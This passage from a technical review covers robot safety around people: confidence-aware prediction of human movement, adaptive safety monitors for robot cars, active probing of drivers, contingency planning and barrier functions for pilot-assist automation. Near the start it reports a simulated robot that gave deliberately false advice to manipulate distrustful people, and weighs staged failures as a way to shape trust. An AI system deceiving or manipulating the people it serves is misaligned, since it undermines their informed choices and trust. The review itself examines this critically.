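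To use such a penalty, the robot would have to know its success rate. Chen and colleagues set the probability that the robot would drop the glass at 90% in their planner. A robot that greatly overestimated its success rate with the glass would clear the bottles first, gain the person's trust by succeeding, and then break the glass when the person let it try. The person would trust the robot too much, even though it had shown them nothing false.

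The Tesla example suggests that experience can persuade people when a warning does not, but the experience doesn't have to be staged. The robot could practise with an unbreakable glass while the person watches, so that they see how often it really drops one. It could also refuse to pick up the breakable glass, which would work even if the person thought it was being too cautious.

These methods differ on the test suggested earlier for cars at a merge, which is whether a method would still work if people knew about it. A robot can openly start with the easy objects, show more images when a mistake would be serious, or ask for help when it predicts an interruption. False advice would stop working, because a person who knew that the robot reversed its recommendations could reverse them back. Dropping a bottle might still work, but for a different reason. A person who knew the policy would take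 the drop as a sign that the robot predicted a later failure, and a warning light could give the same information without wasting a bottle.

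## Keeping a controller safe when its model of the person is wrong

Guo, Shi and Yang's simulated robot gave false advice because it assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends. It never checked this assumption against the person's choices. A controller can instead compare each of the person's actions with what it predicted, and become more cautious when its predictions are wrong.

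Suppose a robot is about to cross a corridor where someone is walking. Its model gives a probability of 0.80 to the person walking on, 0.15 to stopping and 0.05 to turning across the robot's path. The alternative hypothesis is that the person picks one of the three at random. The robot starts by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely. The person then turns. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gave to turning yields 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the model and 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.167 for random choice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model fits drops from 0.5 to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.167) = 0.13.

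The robot's next forecast mixes the two hypotheses in those proportions. Suppose it leaves room for any movement with a probability of at least 0.2. (A real robot would use a far lower limit.)

| What the person has done | Belief that the model fits | Walks on | Stops | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Turned once | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Turned once, then walked on three times | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

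After the turn, the robot guards against all three movements. It stops guarding against another turn only after the person has walked on three times.

The random hypothesis stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as a destination the robot doesn't know about, a wet patch on the floor or a dislike of risk.

A long run of good forecasts can make this check too slow. If the belief has reached 0.99, one turn lowers it only to 0.94, and the person must turn three times in a row to bring it below 0.5. The controller therefore needs to gradually reduce the weight of old evidence.

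### From two hypotheses to a scale of confidence

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* is the origin of this method. It replaces the two hypotheses with about ten values of β, the parameter of the noisily rational model, from nearly random choice upwards. After each movement, the robot updates its belief about β:

b′(β) ∝ P(a_H | s; β) · b(β)

Between updates, the planner moves its belief about β slightly back towards even odds, so that recent movements count most. It then forecasts the person's position by averaging over β, and rejects any point on the robot's path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent. Because the robot can't follow its path exactly, the planner also leaves a margin for the largest tracking error that the robot's controller allows.

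The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 (low confidence) and one with β fixed at 10 (high confidence). When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the adaptive robot kept further away from them than either of the others and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that wasn't in the model, it kept a similar distance and was several seconds faster.

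Surprisingly, the low-confidence robot came closer to people at the spill than the adaptive one did. This may be because a limit on probability can fail when a forecast is very vague. If the forecast gives a person an equal chance of being on any of 200 patches of floor, each patch has a probability of 0.5 per cent, so a robot with a 1 per cent limit can pass through any of them.

The total risk of a path can also exceed the 1 per cent limit. To save time, the planner treats the risk at the most dangerous single moment as the risk of the whole path. A path with five moments at 0.9 per cent each would pass, although its total risk would be 4.4 per cent if the moments were independent. The true risk is between these two figures, because someone who is out of the way at one moment is probably still out of the way at the next. The paper acknowledges that the estimate is optimistic and relies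 on constant replanning to correct it.

### Live tests in a crowded room

People in recordings can't react to a robot. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes running this kind of prediction live, with a wheeled robot among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. The robot inferred each person's destination as well as β, and represented each forecast with 8,192 simulated walkers that a graphics processor moved in parallel.

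A ten-step forecast for one person took about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.5 seconds for the same method in ordinary Python. Most of the advertised 300-fold speedup comes from comparing against slow Python code. Compiled code on an ordinary processor took 0.23 seconds, so the graphics processor was about 29 times faster. That difference still matters for safety, because a person walking at 1.42 metres a second and a robot approaching at 1 metre a second get more than half a metre closer in 0.23 seconds.

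With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious to move well. Lu and colleagues therefore ruled out fast movements for anyone who was standing still. This frees up space but removes the robot's protection against someone who suddenly starts moving. Their planner also penalised a position heavily only if the chance of a collision there reached 10 per cent, ten times the limit in the quadcopter study.

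The study reports near-misses and attributes them to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People also often changed what they were doing because of the robot. The model does not account for these reactions, so it may treat a person who steps aside for the robot as erratic. The study shows that the method is fast enough for live use, but it does not show how safe the method is, because it has no comparison robot and does not give the number of near-misses.

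### When the person may lead or follow

A driver who brakes to let a robot car merge also looks erratic to a model in which drivers ignore robots. The car's confidence falls just when the driver is cooperating, and the car gives up the merge. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, avoid this by letting the driver be either a follower, who responds to the robot's plan, or a leader, who expects the robot to respond:

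follower: P(u_H | s, u_R) ∝ exp(β · R_H(s, u_H, u_R))

leader: P(u_H | s) ∝ exp(β · R_H(s, u_H, u_R*(u_H)))

Here u_H and u_R are courses of action over the next two seconds, R_H is the driver's total reward, and u_R* is the robot's best response to the driver. The robot infers the role and β together. If neither role explains what the driver does, the robot shifts its belief toward low values of β under both roles.

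The robot uses that belief to set limits for a safety monitor, which takes over the steering and brakes when a collision would otherwise become unavoidable. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to clear the entrance to a roundabout and the driver is approaching at 10 metres a second. In that time the driver covers 20 + 2a metres, where a is their acceleration. A monitor that guards against accelerations of up to 4 metres per second squared requires a gap of 28 metres. If the driver has been giving way and the robot rules out any acceleration, 20 metres is enough. If the driver then stops behaving as the model predicts, the monitor requires 28 metres again.

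Tian and colleagues use a monitor that discards any of a driver's possible courses of action with a probability below 0.001 and guards against the most extreme acceleration and steering in the rest. They compared it with a monitor that always guards against everything a driver could physically do. The figures below show how often each monitor overrode the planner at a simulated roundabout.

| Simulated driver | Guards against everything | Adapts its limits |
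|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision, but with 20 runs for each kind of driver, this result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent.

Two further tests show that the monitor needs both the confidence estimate and the roles. When the researchers removed only the confidence estimate, the robot collided in 25 per cent of runs with the driver who ignored it. When they kept the estimate but assumed that drivers never respond to the robot, the override rate for a cooperative driver rose from 4.7 to 24.7.

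They also applied the monitors to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the one that guards against everything, but drivers still broke its limits. This may mean that the limits are too strict, as the researchers conclude, or that people accept risks a robot shouldn't take.

The same idea works with forecasts from a neural network. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the network's forecast of a driver's movements while confidence in it is high, and considers a wider range of movements when confidence falls.

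### Waiting for evidence or provoking it

All of these controllers are passive. They become cautious when the person does something their model didn't predict, but they don't choose actions that would reveal more about the person, and sometimes the evidence won't appear unless the robot does something.

Suppose a robot car is deciding whether to merge in front of a driver who is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. Staying put is worth 0. Merging is worth 4 if the driver is attentive and −10 if the driver is distracted, so its average value is −3. If both kinds of driver behave alike while the robot stays put, a passive robot will wait indefinitely.

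The robot could also edge towards the lane, which lowers its reward by 0.5. An attentive driver eases off nine times in ten, and a distracted one only one time in ten. If the driver eases off, the robot's belief that they are attentive rises to 0.9, and merging is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. The driver eases off half the time, and otherwise the robot stays put, so edging towards the lane is worth 0.5 × 2.6 − 0.5 = 0.8 on average.

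Control engineers use the term dual control for choosing actions both for their direct results and for what they reveal. An explicit dual controller adds a bonus for information to the robot's objective, such as λ times the fall in the entropy of its belief. Either response to the edging lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47. With λ = 3, the bonus is about 1.6, and the robot would edge over even if doing so carried a penalty of 2, although the average result before counting the bonus would then be a loss of 0.7. An implicit dual controller has no such bonus and, like a POMDP solver, values information only for the better decisions it leads to.

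*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) approximates the implicit version with a branching tree of possible futures. For the first few steps, each branch samples what the driver might be like and might do, and the robot's belief changes along the branch. The robot's action affects how far the branches separate, so the planner can identify which actions would distinguish different kinds of drivers. To limit computation, later steps add no branches and leave the belief unchanged.

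In the simulations, the robot had to overtake a driver without knowing how distracted they were or which lane they preferred. In one run, the implicit controller approached along the middle of the road to see how the driver would respond, then swerved to safety when the driver's preferred lane changed. All the planners that didn't probe the driver's response collided. In another run, the implicit controller overtook in 6 seconds, while one of the passive planners was still stuck behind a driver who would have made room.

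Across 100 trials at each planner setting, the implicit controller balanced performance and safety better than the passive planners. The explicit controller also kept collisions low, but with worse driving performance. The implicit controller's collision rate still reached nearly 15 per cent at its least cautious settings. It was also too slow for a real car. Each decision took 0.48 seconds with one other driver and 4 seconds with three other people, while the simulation required a decision every 0.2 seconds.

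### One plan for each possibility

A cheaper approach is to prepare for information without trying to produce it. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, consider a car approaching a pedestrian who may keep walking to the right or turn back to the left. The car prepares a plan for each case, and both plans begin in the same way. It minimises

Σ_θ b(θ) · J(car's plan for θ, pedestrian's plan for θ)

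where θ is the pedestrian's intention, b(θ) its probability and J the car's cost. The two plans must match until a branching time, by which the car expects to know θ.

Suppose a car's planner assigns a penalty of 4 to braking to a halt, whatever the pedestrian does. Easing off has a penalty of 1 if the road clears and 3 if the car has to brake after all. Driving on has a penalty of 0 if the road clears and 100 if it doesn't. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the road clears, the average penalties are 1.4 for easing off, 4 for braking and 20 for driving on. A planner that assumes it will never learn the pedestrian's intention can't plan to resume speed later, so it brakes.

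Peters and colleagues have the car choose the branching time by simulating the pedestrian's next steps under each possible intention. For each one, the car finds when it would be almost certain of the intention (about 96 per cent for two possibilities), then uses the latest of those times.

The simulations covered 70 starting positions in each of two traffic scenes, with five levels of noise in the car's inference. The contingency planner and the planner that assumed its uncertainty would last both failed in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, but the contingency planner achieved lower values of the cost function. Planners that committed to a single forecast failed significantly more often. A version of the contingency planner given the true branching time in advance did better still, so a better estimate of that time could improve the planner.

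The contingency planner's objective does not reward becoming certain of the driver's type sooner. At the merge, both kinds of driver behave alike until the robot edges over, but the objective gives the robot no incentive to edge over just to tell them apart.

### When the person is unsure too

These three methods assume that the person knows more than most people do and that only the robot is uncertain. In Tian and colleagues' model, the follower chooses a response to the robot's whole plan for the next two seconds. In Hu and Fisac's model, the driver's action depends on the robot's current action. Peters and colleagues assume that the person acts rationally under the true hypothesis, which includes anticipating what the car will do.

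A pedestrian who doesn't know whether the car will stop may pause. Suppose the car's model gives a pause a probability of 0.05 whether the pedestrian wants to go left or right. The pause provides no evidence about which way they want to go, but confidence in the model falls to 0.13, as in the corridor, and the car slows down. The pedestrian may read this as giving way, or as a fault, as some people did in Luo and colleagues' virtual street. If they keep waiting to find out, the car observes more pauses, its confidence stays low, and the time of certainty that the contingency planner is designed around keeps getting later.

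Probing can fail more dangerously. In the merging example, suppose a car drifting towards them startles distracted drivers, so that half of them ease off briefly. The robot still assumes that only one in ten will, so it calculates a 90 per cent chance that a driver who eases off is attentive. The correct figure is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64 per cent, at which merging is worth −1.0. Including the penalty for edging over, the robot's policy now loses 1.2 on average, compared with 0 for staying put. A confidence check might not catch the mistake, because the model predicts that an attentive driver will ease off.

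One remedy is for the robot to also infer what the person believes, as Mun and colleagues do in BAIT. The robot must then tell whether a driver is slowing to make room or out of alarm, and the movement may look the same in both cases. A clearer signal from the robot, such as an indicator light, could help more than better inference because it would reduce the driver's uncertainty before they act.

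### Two controllers adapting at once

When a robot and a person both change how they respond, their corrections can combine to cause oscillation. Aircraft engineers study this because pilots adapt to the aircraft they fly, and some flight control systems adapt too.

Suppose a pilot and a flight controller together correct an error x after a delay τ:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The strength of the correction, k, is the pilot's gain multiplied by the controller's. The system settles only if k times the delay, τ, is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a pilot gain of 2, a controller gain of 1.5 and a delay of 0.4 seconds, kτ is 1.2. If either the pilot or the controller responds to a lingering error by increasing the gain by a quarter, kτ becomes 1.5 and the system is still stable. If both do, kτ becomes 1.88 and each correction overshoots by more than the last. Testing an adaptive controller with a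 fixed model of the pilot would miss this problem because only the controller's gain would change.

The best-known pilot model, McRuer's crossover model, is fixed in this sense. It describes only the result of a trained pilot's adaptation. The pilot and aircraft together respond roughly like the equation above, even when the aircraft alone behaves quite differently. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) also models the process of adaptation. Its simulated pilot keeps adjusting so that the combined response approaches the crossover model when the aircraft's behaviour is uncertain. The paper proves stability using a method for systems with delays, based on an energy-like quantity that covers both the recent past and the present. In experiments, the model's responses were similar to those of human operators.

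*An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) pairs an adaptive controller with a pilot model that also adapts and has a reaction delay, so their gains can multiply. The paper notes that some earlier studies combined an adaptive controller with a pilot model that didn't adapt. A proof for a pair that both adapt applies to people only to the extent that they follow the model's adaptation rule. Similar responses in one set of tasks support that rule, but a pilot who panics or stops trusting the controller may adapt differently.

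### Limits that a faulty assistant cannot move

An adaptive controller can also come to treat the effects of its own mistakes as normal. Some shared-control systems for aircraft adjust how much they help the pilot based on the pilot's workload. If faulty automation disturbs the aircraft, the pilot's workload changes too, and the system may take the disturbed flight as its new standard. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) describes a way to prevent this, which is to calculate the safety limits from a simulated flight in which the pilot has no help.

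The simulated flight starts from the aircraft's real state when the automation switches on. It uses a model of the aircraft and a model of the pilot, who turns the error in pitch (the angle of the nose) into a control movement with a fixed gain, some anticipation and some lag. Workload is

w = y² + (dy/dt)²

where y is the pilot's control movement, so large or fast movements count as hard work. The method sets three limits. Workload must stay above a lower bound and below an upper bound, both calculated from the simulated flight, and the real flight must stay close to the simulated one. The lower bound is there because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of what the aircraft is doing.

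A barrier function b turns each limit into a number that is positive inside the limit and zero at its edge. A filter then picks the assistance closest to what the automation requests, subject to

db/dt + γb ≥ 0

This condition lets b fall quickly when b is large but not at all when b reaches zero. For a simple case, let e be the deviation from the unassisted flight, and suppose that assistance u changes it at the rate u − e. With a limit of 1 on e, the barrier is b = 1 − e². At γ = 5, the filter allows u up to 4.25 when e is 0.5, up to 1.43 when e is 0.9 and up to 1 at the limit. A faulty command of 3 therefore passes at first, but the filter reduces it as the deviation grows. Switching the assistance off always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has at least one allowed command.

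Uzun and Yildiz simulated an F-16 fighter whose pilot follows a changing pitch angle. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone.

| Automation | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30% | −13% |
| Command drifts steadily | +14% | +1% |
| Command freezes | +8% | −1% |
| Command reversed | +62% | +11% |
| Command 35 times too strong | +77% | −13% |

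The filter removed most of the harm from every fault, but also more than half the benefit of automation that worked. It changed the automation's command 58 per cent of the time even when the automation worked. An earlier method by the same researchers calculated its limits from the real flight, so the limits moved with the drifting command.

Uzun and Yildiz used the same equations for the pilot in the aircraft and the pilot in the simulated flight, so their tests couldn't show what happens when the pilot model is wrong. A tired pilot, a pilot who pushes harder against a faulty system, or a gust of wind would move the real flight away from the simulated one for reasons unrelated to the assistance. The filter might then cut back help that the pilot needs. A simple first test would be to change the real pilot's gain by a third while keeping the simulated pilot's gain the same.

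### What the guarantees depend on

| Method | What its safety claim requires | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding against every possible movement | A safe starting state, accurate sensing, and correct limits on what the person and robot can physically do | Only on recorded traffic |
| Confidence-aware prediction | Forecast probabilities that are roughly right, and a robot that stays within its tracking margin | Recorded walks and live demonstrations, with near-misses in one |
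| Monitor with adaptive limits | The same as guarding against everything, and a driver who stays within the narrowed limits | Only on recorded traffic |
| Implicit dual control | No guarantee in the version tested, which only penalises collisions | No |
| Contingency games | The true intention is on the robot's list and becomes clear by the branching time | No |
| Adaptive pilot models | A pilot who adapts by the assumed rule | Yes, to check the 2020 model's responses |
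| Barrier functions based on unassisted flight | Known linear models of aircraft and pilot, a pilot who can fly stably alone, and a known target path | No |

Safety also means something different for the barrier method, which keeps workload and deviation within limits. This prevents a crash only if the pilot would have avoided one without assistance.

Only the first method makes no assumption about what the person will choose to do, so it also covers someone who is confused, distracted or testing the robot. Hu and Fisac describe how to add such a monitor to a planner like theirs, so that the planner drives until the monitor has to step in. A wrong model of the person would then slow the robot down without making it unsafe. The delay could be large, since the monitor that guarded against everything the driver might do overrode the planner at a rate of 23.3 even when the simulated driver was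 cooperating.
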